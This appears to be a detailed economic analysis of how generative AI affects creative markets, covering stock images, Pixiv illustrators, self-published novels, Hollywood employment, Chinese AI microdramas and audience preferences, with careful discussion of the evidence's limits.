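Human artists' output fell by about 17% in searches for pictures of people, against 23% elsewhere. The site requires a signed release from anyone recognisable in a picture, and Goldberg and Lam suggest that this helped photographers of real people stand out. They originally found that AI images added variety to the site, but Goldberg's update found that the AI images cluster tightly around similar characteristics and that human artists have moved into niches.

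AI products don't always sell well. CGTrader, a marketplace for the 3D models that game designers and architects use, began accepting AI-made models in about mid-2025. One in six uploads is now AI-made, but these models account for only 2.6% of sales and about 1% of revenue, according to Fortune (2026). The average sale of an AI-made model brings in less than half as much as the sale of a human-made one. Comparing uploads with sales slightly understates how well AI models sell if the sales figures cover CGTrader's whole catalogue of more than two million models, most of which predate the AI ones. The gap is still large. A likely reason is that a 3D model has to work inside a customer's game or building plan, whereas a stock photograph only has to look right.

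### How did human artists respond?

Artists began to leave the stock site before it sold any AI images. In the six months after the announcement, the number of active artists in the exposed markets fell by 16% relative to the brand markets. Some may have left in protest or because they expected prices and sales to get worse. A fall in human output therefore doesn't prove that AI has already taken the customers.

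*Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) uses better data for separating these explanations. It covers nearly 10.5 million posts on Pixiv, the Japanese art site, around the October 2022 launch of NovelAI, a generator that was unusually good at anime-style pictures. By November, AI accounted for about 22% of new illustrations but only 4% of new comics. NovelAI didn't keep a character's clothes or hair the same from one picture to the next, which matters far more in a comic than in a single illustration. Kim and colleagues therefore used comic artists as the comparison group.

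Illustrators' uploads fell 10% relative to comic artists' uploads. The fall was 14% for illustrators who linked to places where they sold their work, and about 15% for the most prolific 1%. The least productive half uploaded 7% more, perhaps because AI helped them with sketches. This pattern helps explain why earlier studies of successful artists, which Kim and colleagues cite, found larger falls of 21% to 38%.

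Viewers' attention fell by more than output did. New bookmarks per illustration dropped by roughly 30% relative to comics. Bookmarks don't pay illustrators directly, but illustrators on Pixiv make a living by turning admirers into paying subscribers or clients. The drop was also larger where there was more AI competition, which protest alone would not explain. In a franchise where AI pictures came to equal half the previous flow of illustrations, the fitted relationship implies about 45% fewer bookmarks than in one with no AI pictures. Uploads also fell more where there was more AI competition, but that relationship is weaker and could be due to chance.

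Almost all of this competition came from newcomers. Fewer than 0.5% of established illustrators switched to using mainly AI. The typical AI-using newcomer uploaded 15 pictures a month, ten times as many as an established illustrator. The illustrators most exposed to AI used fewer of the tags that AI users favoured and drew characters from more franchises.

The Pixiv results cover only six months after the launch, because Kim and colleagues ended their study period before the site changed its AI rules in May 2023. Comic artists are also an imperfect comparison group. About a fifth of them posted nearly as many illustrations as comics, so AI probably hurt some of them too, which would make the estimated losses too small. But bookmarks for illustrations had already dipped relative to comics in August 2022, when a large comics convention may have led comic artists to post more of their work.

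### Did a flood of AI books hurt human authors?

The most direct test of dilution concerns novels. Chakrabarty and colleagues took a random sample of self-published romance, crime, fantasy and other genre fiction released on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026, ending up with 14,419 books. They obtained the full text of each by asking authors, borrowing from libraries or buying copies. One of the five biggest publishers supplied daily sales figures up to June 2026.

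None of the books disclosed whether they contained AI text, so Chakrabarty and colleagues ran every chapter through Pangram, a commercial AI detector. Pangram divides text into passages and labels each one. A book's score is the percentage of its passages that the detector did not label as human-written. They sorted the books into three groups:

- **No AI text:** no flagged passages (63% of books).
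- **Light AI text:** up to 25% flagged (17%).
- **Substantial AI text:** more than 25% flagged (20%).

In tests, the detector wrongly flagged 0.04% of human texts. If a novel had 200 passages, each with that chance of being wrongly flagged, about 8% of novels written entirely by humans would end up in the "light" group. Almost none would reach the "substantial" group, so the estimate that a fifth of the books are heavily AI-written looks fairly safe.

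These AI-heavy books grew from almost none of the sample's sales in early 2023 to about 20% by the second quarter of 2026. By the end of the period, they also made up 31% of new entrants to the top 25 sellers in their genres. Most sold little, but a few did very well, and the most successful brought in $643,000 from about 80,000 sales.

The number of books selling in a quarter grew 19-fold, while revenue grew only 9-fold. Much of this gap could come from how the sample works, which makes it weaker evidence of dilution than it appears. The sample contains only books released since January 2023, so it starts almost empty and fills up with older titles, which usually sell less than new ones. Even if authors had released the same number of books every quarter, the cumulative total would have grown 13-fold.

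Chakrabarty and colleagues avoid this in a better test, which compares books' revenue from pre-orders to 90 days after release. Among books with no AI text that sold at least one copy, average revenue was lower for 2025 releases than for 2023 releases in seven of eight genres. The drop can't come from averaging in poorly selling AI books, because the calculation excludes them.

Something other than AI could explain the fall in revenue per human-written book. Revenue rose by 35% in only one group, which contains fantasy, supernatural and horror novels. AI reached these genres last and spread least in them, so Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that a general slump is an unlikely cause of the losses elsewhere. But a fashion for fantasy would produce the same exception. Revenue per book also rose in 2024, when AI books were already multiplying, before falling in 2025. And authors who started using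 AI dropped out of the "no AI text" group, so its average may have fallen partly because its membership changed.

Chakrabarty and colleagues measured exposure as AI-heavy books' share of the released catalogue for each genre and month. Books with no AI text held 88% of the top 25 places where exposure was lowest and 63% where it was highest. Since the number of places is fixed, human authors must lose some whenever AI books gain them, so the drop doesn't show how much money they lost.

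The results for Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription service, are more informative about how dilution works. In genres with a larger share of books on the service, the lead of books with no AI text over AI-heavy ones was 8.5 percentage points smaller in sales and 8.4 points smaller in revenue. This would be expected if subscribers can try an unknown book for free and every AI book competes for the same borrowing. The genres differ in other ways too, and Chakrabarty and colleagues do not treat the gap as an effect of the service.

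AI-heavy books sold worse than average at every cutoff tested. With the 25% cutoff, they made up 20% of titles and 12% of sales. Raising the cutoff to 50% reduced those shares to 15% and 8%, and lowering it to 10% raised them to 25% and 16%.

Chakrabarty and colleagues describe their comparisons as "associational". Their study doesn't use a difference-in-differences design, and it gives no single figure for how much human authors lost because of AI. Dilution is probably the best explanation for the overall pattern, especially given the Pixiv results, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence of substitution from the stock site.

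### What carries over to film?

Stock footage should behave most like these markets, because customers search for it much as they search for stock images. People who sell footage will probably lose sales too, but how many is hard to predict, partly because customers who can generate their own clips may not visit a stock site at all.

Feature films are sold under different conditions. Chakrabarty and colleagues expect dilution where entry is cheap, customers return for familiar kinds of work, and human and AI products compete in the same rankings without labels. They mention music, stock media and short-form writing as markets that share several of these conditions. A video site open to everyone also meets most of them, but a cinema chain doesn't. Cinemas have a limited number of screens, and AI-made features would take screenings from studios only if somebody chose to show them. A subscription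 streaming service resembles Kindle Unlimited in how viewers pay, but it normally decides which films to license.

Stars may also protect films. The stock site offers slight support for this, since human artists did better in markets for pictures of people, but those pictures show anonymous models who signed releases, not film stars. Drawing famous characters did not protect illustrators on Pixiv, who lost more attention in the franchises where AI was most common. Most of them were drawing characters they didn't own, however, while a studio that owns its characters can sue to keep AI versions off the market and can advertise its film as the real one.

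The comic artists on Pixiv are perhaps the closest match to film-makers, because both need characters to look the same from one image to the next. How well the comic artists did should give film-makers little comfort, because those artists were competing with a generator from 2022, and current video models are much better at consistency. If the need for consistent characters protected comics, that protection is now much weaker for both comics and film.

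The freelance results are relevant to film crews rather than to finished films. Film work could respond more slowly than freelance illustration did. A client who wants a logo can cancel the job and generate one the same afternoon, but a studio has contracts, unions and a director to satisfy, and its shots must fit together. When a studio does change its methods, though, it affects many more jobs at once.

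### Did the copying cause these losses?

Each of these studies compares markets or workers more exposed to AI with others less exposed. None compares generators trained on unlicensed works with similar generators trained on licensed works, so they can't show whether the use of unlicensed works made a difference.

The Pixiv study comes closer than most to isolating the effect of training material, because the amount of AI art varied by franchise. Kim and colleagues attribute this variation partly to how much training material was available and how strictly owners such as Disney enforced their rights. But popularity and the existence of specialised models also mattered, and the study doesn't separate these causes.

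Chakrabarty and colleagues also searched the novels for phrases of at least five words that appeared in no more than five books in Google's collection and nowhere in a huge sample of the web. These phrases made up 45% of the text of the 50 highest-earning AI-heavy books, against 38% for the 50 highest-earning books with no AI text. Among the 200 top-earning AI-heavy books, those with more of these phrases earned more, but there was no clear relationship among the human-written bestsellers. This fits the idea that material learned from existing books helps AI books sell. However, the difference between the two relationships was not quite statistically significant, and shared phrases do not show that a model copied any particular book. The human-written bestsellers also contained many of these phrases, at twice the 19% share found in literary prizewinners.

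Copying can also reduce human output without competition. Kim and colleagues cite a study in which photographers uploaded fewer pictures after their work was used to train AI. The photographers were reacting to that use, whether or not any customers had bought AI images instead.

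## Has AI reduced jobs and spending in film and television?

American film and television production employs about a third fewer people than at its peak in October 2022. AI probably caused little of that fall, because most of it came before the public could use good video generators. The best evidence for an AI effect is a recent drop in filming for commercials, but that drop has another plausible explanation.

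### How far jobs and filming have fallen

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Picture this* (2026) gives monthly counts of payroll jobs in American film and video production. FilmLA, the non-profit that handles Los Angeles film permits, counts "shoot days", each being one crew's permission to film on location for a day. The table combines yearly averages of the bureau's figures with the shoot-day totals in FilmLA's *Rising California Film & TV Tax Credit Productions Signal Growing Industry Momentum* (2026).

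| Year | US production jobs | Los Angeles shoot days |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 243,700 | 36,540 |
| 2021 | 257,800 | 37,709 |
| 2022 | 280,100 | 36,792 |
| 2023 | 227,700 | 24,873 |
| 2024 | 217,000 | 23,480 |
| 2025 | 193,300 | 19,694 |

The size of the job loss depends heavily on the starting year. Jobs fell by 31% between 2022 and 2025, but 2022 was an unusually good year, and the fall since 2019 is 21%. The monthly figures also fluctuate. The bureau counted 289,100 jobs in October 2022 and a preliminary 185,200 in February 2026, but its January 2026 figure was 15,000 higher than February's.

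The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Motion Picture and Sound Recording Industries* gives figures for later in 2026, but they cover a wider group that includes cinemas and recording studios. Employment in this group was 330,400 in July and 328,400 in October, while the unemployment rate among its workers apparently rose from 7.9% to 19.3%. Much of that rise is probably noise, because the rate comes from a general household survey that probably reaches few film workers, and it nearly doubled between September and October while employers were reporting more jobs.

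Payroll figures also leave out the self-employed. *Employment for Information*, a page in the online economic database FRED, has an index of film and video employment that includes them. The index fell 16% from 2022 to 2025, while payroll jobs in production and cinemas together fell 21%. Either freelancers lost less work than employees did, or some people who lost staff jobs started working for themselves.

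Spending seems to have held up better recently. The production tracker ProdPro's *2026 TV & Film Outlook Report* describes a market that stabilised in the second half of 2025. TheWrap's *US Finally Stems the Bleeding in Film Production* (2026) reports that spending on American shoots also stabilised in early 2026, after the country's share of global production had fallen for four years. Over the longer term, McKinsey's *What AI could mean for film and TV production* projects that American spending on original programmes will fall by 2% a year as buyers turn to sports rights and licensed shows. That projection doesn't include any effect of AI.

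Steady spending and falling employment could mean that AI is replacing labour, or that more of the money is being spent abroad. ProdPro's spending figures include foreign-language productions commissioned by American platforms, and money spent abroad creates little work for American crews. ProdPro also estimates budgets with a model trained on the costs of past productions. If a studio used AI to make a series for 20% less, the estimate might not reflect the saving until ProdPro updated its model, so its figures are a poor measure of savings from AI.

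### Most of the jobs went too early

The monthly job figures fall into four periods.

| Period | Change in US production jobs | Share of the total fall |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 to April 2023 | −37,300 | 36% |
| April 2023 to February 2024 | −19,000 | 18% |
| February to November 2024 | −36,000 | 35% |
| November 2024 to February 2026 | −11,600 | 11% |

The first loss came before the writers' strike began in May 2023, while video generators were still making short, badly distorted clips. A more likely cause is the end of the streaming boom, when companies that had spent heavily to win subscribers began trying to make a profit. *LA Film Industry Faces Crisis* (Hall, 2026) reports that the number of streaming series made nationally rose from 260 in 2019 to 539 in 2022, then fell to 414 in 2025. The payroll count also dropped by 35,700 in January 2023 alone, and part of such an abrupt drop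 may come from how the bureau compiles the figures.

The second period covers the writers' and actors' strikes, which stopped production for a combined 191 days, according to TheWrap's *Los Angeles Production Sinks 5.6% to Lowest on Record Outside of Pandemic*. Employment fell to 204,100 in October 2023 and recovered to 232,800 by February 2024.

Employment then fell again, this time without a strike. OpenAI showed its Sora video generator to the public in February 2024 but didn't release it until December. By then the industry had already lost nearly nine-tenths of the jobs it would lose by February 2026. It has lost about 12,000 jobs since then, or about 6,000 if we average the last three months to reduce noise.

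This doesn't quite set an upper limit on AI's effect. Writers and concept artists faced competition from text and image generators well before Sora. Investors can also react to a technology before it works, as when the producer Tyler Perry halted an $800 million expansion of his Atlanta studio in February 2024 after seeing Sora's demonstration clips. AI may also have prevented a recovery in 2025, and a missing recovery would not show up as a fall. Still, blaming AI for most of the 100,000 lost jobs requires explaining why so many disappeared before studios could have used it to replace a shoot.

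*AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class* (Politano, 2026) makes the best case for a larger effect. The American creative industries have lost more than 200,000 jobs in four years, about 50,000 of them in the past year, and the losses have recently sped up. Politano's clearest evidence is that every digital branch of the arts is losing jobs while live entertainment is growing. This is a rough difference-in-differences comparison, with live entertainment as the group not exposed to AI. But social media, Hollywood mergers and foreign production also hurt film much more than they hurt concerts, so the comparison can't isolate AI's effect. Politano acknowledges these other causes and doesn't estimate AI's share of the job losses.

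### Much of the work moved

When a production moves from Los Angeles to Budapest, Californian crews lose work but other workers gain it. If AI replaced the work, nobody would get those jobs. The location of job losses can therefore help distinguish the effects of relocation from those of AI.

Los Angeles has lost a lot of work to other places. Hall describes a November 2026 analysis by Los Angeles County and the consultancy CVL Economics, which found that film production in the county fell by 52% between 2019 and 2025. The analysis attributed more than three-quarters of that decline to lost market share, which leaves less than 13 percentage points of the decline for everything that reduced film production in general, including AI. The county's share of streaming series fell from 34.6% to 23.6% over the same years, but the total number of series grew enough that the county made slightly more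 in 2025 (about 98) than in 2019 (about 90).

Studios were moving production abroad long before generative AI. Several Hollywood unions commissioned the accountants Ernst & Young to study major studios' spending on films with budgets of at least $5 million. *Hollywood Spends More Than Half of Its Film Budgets Outside the US* (Fuster, 2026) reports that the share going to films shot at least partly in the United States fell from 74% in 1999 to 42% in 2024. Labor Heritage Foundation's *Hollywood Unions Warn U.S. Film & TV Production Is On The Brink* (2026) adds that the share of cast and crew working on such films fell from 72% to 43%, and that for television it fell from 86% to 58%. The unions had a reason to publish these figures because they want a federal tax incentive, but only an enormous exaggeration would change the conclusion that studios have moved a lot of work abroad.

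Tax credits can also bring work back. California expanded its scheme in July 2025. *On-Location Filming in LA Drops 4.8%* (2026) reports that subsidised film and television projects accounted for 505 shoot days in Los Angeles in the third quarter of 2026, up from 242 a year earlier. The CBS drama *Tracker* moved there from British Columbia for its fourth season, and its showrunner, Elwood Reid, credited the incentive. Total shoot days in Los Angeles still fell to 4,171, which was 38.5% below the average of the previous five third quarters.

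Relocation can't explain everything, because some of the places that attract American productions are struggling too. Britain offers generous tax relief, yet the number of British-made films and shows released there fell by 13% between 2022 and 2025. *UK crew unemployment rose as volume of film and TV releases fell* (Tabbara, 2026) reports an estimate that British production crews worked at only 50% to 55% of capacity in 2025. AI might be reducing the labour needed for each release, which could help explain why crews had so little work when releases fell by only 13%. But releases also lag behind shooting, the boom had drawn in extra workers, and film freelancers have gaps between jobs even in good years.

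The *2026 Tri-State Film & Television Report* (2026), from the property company CBRE, describes the New York area as the only major American market where production starts have returned to their pre-2023 level. Producers in Los Angeles can buy the same AI software, so the software alone can't explain why only New York has recovered. CBRE blames mergers and tighter budgets for the national drop in production.

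Mergers also cut jobs directly. Hall cites a separate report estimating that Paramount Skydance's acquisition of Warner Bros. Discovery could put about 6,000 jobs at risk worldwide, including 2,495 in Greater Los Angeles. If the company makes those cuts, job totals for 2027 will fall for a reason that has little to do with generated video.

### Reality shows, commercials and effects

Reality television lost the most shoot days in Los Angeles, falling from 10,049 in 2022 to 3,440 in 2025, which accounts for 39% of the city's total loss. AI is an unlikely replacement for these shows because they film real people, such as the contestants in a singing contest. Reality shoots had boomed after the pandemic began and have now returned to roughly their 2019 level of 3,484 days. The decline extends beyond Los Angeles, as Luminate's *2025 Film TV Year End Report* (2026) describes a 31% drop in the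 volume of unscripted production.

Commercials fit the AI explanation better. Their shoot days barely changed in 2024, then fell by 15% in 2025, as video generators improved. FilmLA's *California Film Tax Incentives Continue to Create Job Opportunities in Scripted Production* (2026) reports that they were down another 21.5% from a year earlier in the second quarter of 2026. In the third quarter, they were down 15.9%, while television filming fell by only 2.8% and feature filming rose slightly.

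However, California gives no tax credit for commercials, so a fairer comparison is with films and scripted shows that didn't get one either. FilmLA's figures imply that their shoot days fell from about 920 in the third quarter of 2025 to about 750 a year later, or 19%, slightly more than commercials did. The comparison is imperfect because some productions that would have filmed in the city anyway now receive credits and drop out of the unsubsidised group. Commercials had also fallen by 39% between 2021 and 2023, before good video generators existed. AI may well be taking some of this work now, but the Los Angeles figures alone don't show that it is. A fall in commercial shoots in the cheaper places that compete with Los Angeles would be much stronger evidence.

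Shoot days for online content rose by 16.3% in the third quarter of 2026, to 556, almost as many as for commercials. FilmLA links the growth to short and vertical programmes, which include microdramas. Crews are therefore finding some new work in a format that AI producers have also entered.

Data on which occupations lost work would be even more informative. If AI were the main cause, storyboard artists and effects artists should have lost more work than electricians and drivers, whereas all of them should have lost work if production had moved or stopped. Hall reports that the number of film and television businesses in Los Angeles County fell by 17.2% between 2021 and 2025. The decline affected caterers, prop houses and soundstages as well as post-production companies. This looks more like the result of fewer shoots than of automated effects, though caterers would also lose work if an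 advertisement were generated entirely by AI.

Visual effects and animation should provide the clearest test of AI's effect on jobs, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics' summary of the industry lists actors, producers, directors and cashiers, but not effects artists or animators. Anecdotes cannot easily fill this gap. Technicolor, which owned the effects company MPC, collapsed in February 2025, and thousands of artists in Britain, Canada, India and elsewhere lost their jobs or had to find new employers. Its chief executive blamed the slow recovery from the pandemic, a costly separation from its former parent company and the writers' strike. Those explanations are plausible, since effects companies have little work when filming stops. In August 2026 the bureau's *Employment Projections* (2026) introduced categories that compare occupations by their exposure to AI, which may eventually allow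 a better test.

Official figures show that output per hour in film and sound recording rose by 21% in 2023 and 6.7% in 2024, but these gains are not clear evidence of automation. In 2023, strikes kept crews at home while studios could still earn money from finished films and old series. Output rose by 3.7% that year and labour fell by 14.8%. In 2024, output fell by 1.4% and labour by 6.5%. AI savings might explain part of the larger fall in labour that year, but studios could also have been releasing work they had shot earlier.

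### What producers say they have done with AI

The best-known example is *El Eternauta*, an Argentine science-fiction series that Netflix released in April 2025. In July, Netflix's co-chief executive Ted Sarandos told investors that the production had used generative AI for a shot of a building collapsing in Buenos Aires. He said the team finished the sequence ten times faster than it could have with ordinary effects tools, and that the series could not have afforded it otherwise.

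Both statements come from a company with an interest in impressing its investors, and Sarandos didn't publish the hours or costs behind them. If he was right that the series couldn't have afforded conventional effects for the sequence, no effects company lost work on it, so its diversion ratio was zero. The speed matters more for future productions that could afford conventional effects. Even then, making one sequence ten times faster saves little overall. If the sequence accounts for 2% of a show's effects work, the total falls by only 1.8%.

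Other uses replace small pieces of work within a production. Netflix told shareholders in October 2025 that the makers of *Happy Gilmore 2* had used generative AI to help make characters look younger in the opening scene, and that the producers of *Billionaires' Bunker* had used it to explore costume and set designs before filming. Concept artists do similar design work, but Netflix didn't say whether the production hired fewer of them.

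Film-makers have also used AI to change recorded speech. Dávid Jancsó, the editor of *The Brutalist*, said in January 2025 that he had used voice software to improve the lead actors' Hungarian after attempts to re-record the difficult lines failed. David Fincher has described using AI to alter dialogue in his film about the stuntman Cliff Booth. If an actor could have re-recorded a line successfully, this kind of software saves a studio session and some of the sound crew's time, but it doesn't remove the actor from the film.

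These examples show that some professional productions use generative AI, but not how common this is. Politano points out that media companies are reluctant to discuss their use of AI because they fear a public backlash and want to protect the copyright in what they make. Companies are more likely to publicise a spectacular shot that they couldn't otherwise have afforded than a decision to hire fewer artists.

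### How the 2024 forecasts have done

Early in 2024, CVL Economics published a forecast for several groups, including the Animation Guild, a union for animation workers. It had surveyed 300 entertainment executives and managers late in 2023, and three-quarters of them said generative AI had already helped their division eliminate, reduce or consolidate jobs. From their answers, CVL estimated that AI would affect about 118,500 American jobs in film, television and animation by 2026, roughly a fifth of the total.

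American production payrolls fell by almost 20% between January 2024 and February 2026, but the similarity to the forecast doesn't show that the forecast was accurate. It covered jobs affected by AI, not the total decline, and used a much broader count of the workforce than the payroll figures above. The executives' companies were also already cutting budgets when they answered, and they may have credited AI with cuts that they would have made anyway. In its own 2026 work for Los Angeles County, CVL attributes most of the local fall in film production to competition from other places.

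In December 2024, CISAC, an international federation of societies that collect royalties for creators, published a forecast that 21% of audiovisual creators' revenue would be at risk by 2028. Its consultants projected how much revenue AI-made music and video would earn and what share of it would come at the expense of human creators. The result depends heavily on the share they assumed, and nobody had good data on it for film. CISAC's members also have an interest in a large number, because they want AI developers to pay for licences.

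Payroll figures can't confirm or refute that forecast, because many of the creators CISAC's members represent are screenwriters and directors who earn royalties when broadcasters and streaming services show their work. Their income could fall while crews kept working, or stay steady for years after crews lost their jobs. A proper test would track royalty payments for comparable programmes until 2028.

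### What the unions tried to prevent

Film workers took the threat of AI seriously while the technology was still limited. The contract that ended the 2023 writers' strike barred studios from treating AI as a writer or requiring writers to use it. The actors' contract required consent and payment for digital replicas of performers. Also in 2023, IATSE, the union for stage and film crews, adopted principles that accepted AI as a tool for its members as long as they didn't lose their jobs to it, according to Duke University.

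These terms are evidence of what workers feared, but not of how many jobs AI has taken. They also protect some workers much better than others. An actor can refuse permission for a digital copy of her face, while an effects artist usually has no similar right over a generated explosion. A studio can follow all of the writers' and actors' terms and still use a generator to reduce the work it sends to effects companies.

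By October 2026 several unions were also campaigning together over foreign production, using the Ernst & Young study as their main evidence. The campaign doesn't mean they had stopped worrying about AI. Congress can vote for a tax credit, and *Tracker*'s move from British Columbia suggests that a credit can bring crews work within a season.

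## Do audiences watch AI-made video instead of professional productions?

Chinese viewers of microdramas (serials made for phones, with episodes of a minute or two) now watch a lot of AI-made drama, and actors in live-action microdramas have lost much of their work. The first AI-made feature to reach Chinese cinemas flopped. AI clips are common on social video sites, but the available studies count clips rather than viewing time. In advertising, AI-made images have done about as well as human-made ones.

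### AI microdramas in China

China released about 490,000 microdramas in the first nine months of 2026, more than 90% of them AI-made, according to *AI-made micro-dramas boom in China as industry turns to quality* (Zhang, 2026), an article from the state news agency Xinhua. The regulator counted 33,000 in all of 2025, according to *中国微短剧正成为第四大全球性视听产品新业态* (廖 and 刘, 2026), so output appears to have grown 15-fold.

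The real growth was probably smaller. According to *2026中国AI短剧行业发展与受众洞察报告* (2026), a study by the marketing company 明略科技, the regulator brought AI and animated series into its main review system only in November 2025 and gave producers until the end of March 2026 to register old ones. The study cites a count of about 36,600 older animated series still running in January 2026. That is more than the regulator's 2025 total for microdramas of every kind, which suggests that the total left out many of the older series.

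The AI share is uncertain too. Beijing Review's *The rise of AI-generated micro-dramas* (2026) gives an industry association's counts, in which AI accounts for 95% of releases in the first quarter but only 64% in the second. The 64% is probably wrong, because the second-quarter count includes 86,000 live-action dramas, whereas the nine-month figures allow for fewer than 49,000. A count of 86,000 would also mean that crews shot more than twice as many dramas in three months as the whole industry released in 2025, at a time when actors were complaining that they had no work.

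Few of these series succeed. Huang Qiang, an executive at the Chinese technology company Kunlun Tech, said at the conference Zhang covered that about 2,450 of the 490,000, or 0.5%, became hits. That is still a large number, since more than 7% of the 33,000 microdramas in 2025 would have had to succeed to match it.

Producers can afford so many failures because each series costs little to make. ChinaTechNews' *AI micro dramas turn China's entertainment industry on its head* (2026), a repost of an Australian ABC report, puts the cost at about a tenth of a live-action shoot. Beijing Review describes an office worker with no film training, known online as A Yan, who spends $150 to $300 on a three-minute episode. His most popular episode received more than 4.5 million likes.

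The revenue figures are less striking than the output figures. 中国证券报 (2026) cites the data company DataEye's estimate that AI short dramas earned over 22 billion yuan ($3.3 billion) from January to May and could reach 40 billion for the year. Zhang reports a forecast of more than 120 billion yuan for all microdramas. For 2025, DataEye研究院's *2025年微短剧行业数据报告* estimates a total of about 100 billion yuan, including nearly 20 billion for animated series, many of which were AI-made.

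| Billions of yuan | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|
| All microdramas | 100 | 120 |
| AI or animated | 20 | 40 |
| Everything else, mostly live action | 80 | 80 |

On these numbers, AI dramas make up over 90% of new titles but earn a third of revenue, and live-action revenue hasn't fallen. I would not rely on the live-action finding, because the forecasts come from different sources and the AI and animated categories don't match exactly. Live-action revenue also includes money from older series, which gives no new work to the people who made them.

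The platforms also have a stake in this boom. ByteDance owns the video app Douyin and the largest free microdrama app, Hongguo, and sells the Seedance generator. Kuaishou owns a video app and the Kling generator. Both companies pay people to make AI series, and 明略科技 reports that Douyin tripled its guaranteed payments in January, to between 900,000 and 3.6 million yuan. Some of the output therefore reflects subsidies rather than demand. Play counts are also hard to compare. *QuestMobile 2026年短剧营销行业报告* (杨, 2026) lists the most-played new microdrama of January to May at 527 million plays, while ChinaTechNews describes a 2026 hit with 6.08 billion views.

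Early AI dramas seem to have attracted a somewhat different audience than microdramas as a whole. In 明略科技's February survey of 1,000 microdrama viewers, 36.8% had watched an AI drama in the past month, counting live-action dramas made with AI help. Men were 62% of those viewers but only 39% of microdrama viewers overall, which implies that about 58% of the men and 23% of the women had watched one. QuestMobile, which measures app use, found that fantasy drew 82% of AI-drama viewers but 35% of microdrama viewers in general. Fantasy is expensive to film, so many of these series may have had no live-action rival.

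That has probably changed. By the second quarter, AI dramas with realistic human characters made up 70.6% of new titles on Douyin, according to 月狐数据's *2026年Q2移动互联网 行业数据研究报告* (2026). These dramas compete much more directly with series that use actors. 廖 and 刘 report that AI dramas were also over 60% of the microdramas China exported by the end of September, in an overseas market worth more than $6 billion a year.

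### What happened to the actors

By July 2026, pay had fallen by more than 50% for leading microdrama actors and more than 80% for mid-level ones, according to China's state broadcaster CCTV, cited in *Out-of-work Chinese actors turn to theme parks as immersive characters* (Chen, 2026). Extras were earning less than 100 yuan ($15) a day, and some actors now play martial arts heroes at tourist attractions. Chen blames both AI and shrinking investment, but AI is more likely the main cause, given the timing and the companies' own behaviour. Oksana, an actress, told the ABC that many companies that used to hire her had switched to AI and stopped shooting live action.

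It is unclear how many people have lost work. *2025年中国微短剧产业格局与就业发展报告* (张, 蒋 and colleagues, 2026) estimates that microdramas directly employed about 690,000 people in 2025, for a total of 36.85 million days of work. That is an average of only 53 days each, so most must have had other work or long gaps between jobs. A comparable estimate for 2026 would show how much of this work has been lost.

Some newcomers have benefited from AI video. *AI opens new creative doors, raises new concerns across China's screen industry* (Li and Li, 2026) describes a monster thriller, made by a team of three, whose first three episodes each got more than a million likes. Its makers say they could never have afforded to film it. But a hit made by three people doesn't replace the jobs on a live-action set, even if it draws the same audience.

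The Chinese government is trying to preserve live action. 陈 (2026) reports in *前8个月上线微短剧43万部 AI剧占比超九成* that in September the regulator called live action the main source of high-quality drama and said platforms should fund it and give it its own section. New rules also require a visible AI label on every episode. The regulator had by then removed 68,000 microdramas for breaking its rules. These measures make the Chinese market a less reliable guide to what viewers elsewhere would choose, because officials and platforms both influence what Chinese viewers see.

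### Feature films and long series

The AI-generated science-fiction thriller *Sanxingdui: Future Past* opened in Chinese cinemas in October. It cost $1.5 million and had taken about $180,000 by 26 October, according to *China's first AI-generated film to get a theatrical release flops* (Ganglani, 2026). Online reactions were mixed. One viewer said they were "totally traumatized", while another liked the freedom that cheap production gives storytellers. Stanley Rosen, a scholar of Chinese film, told Ganglani that the public accepts AI in short videos but is highly sceptical of it in major features.

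One flop is weak evidence for that view, because many cheap films with human casts also fail, and this one charged full ticket prices without famous actors. A fairer test would compare several AI features with live-action films of similar budget, genre and number of screenings.

The film is more informative about costs. TechSpot's *China's first fully AI-generated movie flops at the box office* (2026) reports that its takings didn't cover its AI computing bill. That bill must therefore have exceeded $180,000, or $1,800 for each of the film's 100 minutes. This minimum is about three times the earlier upper estimate of $61,000 for ninety minutes of footage, so the film's makers evidently discarded far more than nineteen clips in twenty or paid for more expensive settings.

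Television has been quicker to show long AI productions. Hunan TV and its streaming service Mango TV began showing *后西游记*, an AI-made sequel to *Journey to the West*, on 31 August. *传媒互联网行业长视频3Q26*, a note for investors (张 and 焦, 2026), reports that the series took about 70% less time to make than conventional 3D animation and cost less than a tenth as much. A television channel has a fixed number of hours to fill, so the series took a slot from another programme, however many people watched it. Animators are the most likely to lose work because of the series.

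### How much social video is AI-made?

Kapwing, a video-editing software company, opened a new YouTube account and recorded the first 500 Shorts (short vertical videos) it was shown. It classed 104 of them, or 21%, as AI-generated, according to The Decoder's *One in five YouTube Shorts shown to new users is AI-generated slop*. Kapwing put the share on TikTok at nearly 60% in May 2026, according to The Next Web's *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop*.

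Neither number applies to ordinary users. A new account has no viewing history, so its recommendations may differ greatly from those of someone who has used the app for years. For TikTok, Kapwing's reviewers started from popular tags in 20 categories and looked for obvious signs of AI, so they would have missed the most convincing clips. The choice of tags could also have raised or lowered the result. Kapwing has a commercial interest in the subject. Search Engine Journal points out that no one has measured whether the platforms' new controls on AI content change what new users see.

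These are also shares of videos shown, which can be very different from shares of viewing time. Suppose 21% of clips are AI-made, and viewers swipe past them after three seconds but watch other clips for fifteen. AI clips would then make up about 5% of viewing time. If viewers instead watched AI clips for longer than other clips, the AI share of viewing time would be above 21%.

The fact-checking organisation Science Feedback uses a better method, taking random samples of posts in Europe weighted by how many people see them. Its report *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* found AI content in 24% of misleading TikTok posts and 19% of misleading YouTube posts. These shares cover only misinformation, so they don't show how common AI content is in video as a whole. But more than 83% of the AI posts had no label, so researchers can't measure AI viewing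 by counting labels.

### What people prefer in tests

Experiments with pictures show that people rate work lower when they believe AI made it. In *Humans versus AI* (Bellaiche, Shahi and colleagues, 2023), people rated AI-made paintings that were randomly labelled as human or AI work. They liked the paintings labelled "human" more and found them more beautiful, profound and valuable. *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity* (Horton, White and Iyengar, 2023) found a similar effect across six experiments with 2,965 participants, even among people who said they couldn't tell AI-made art from human-made art.

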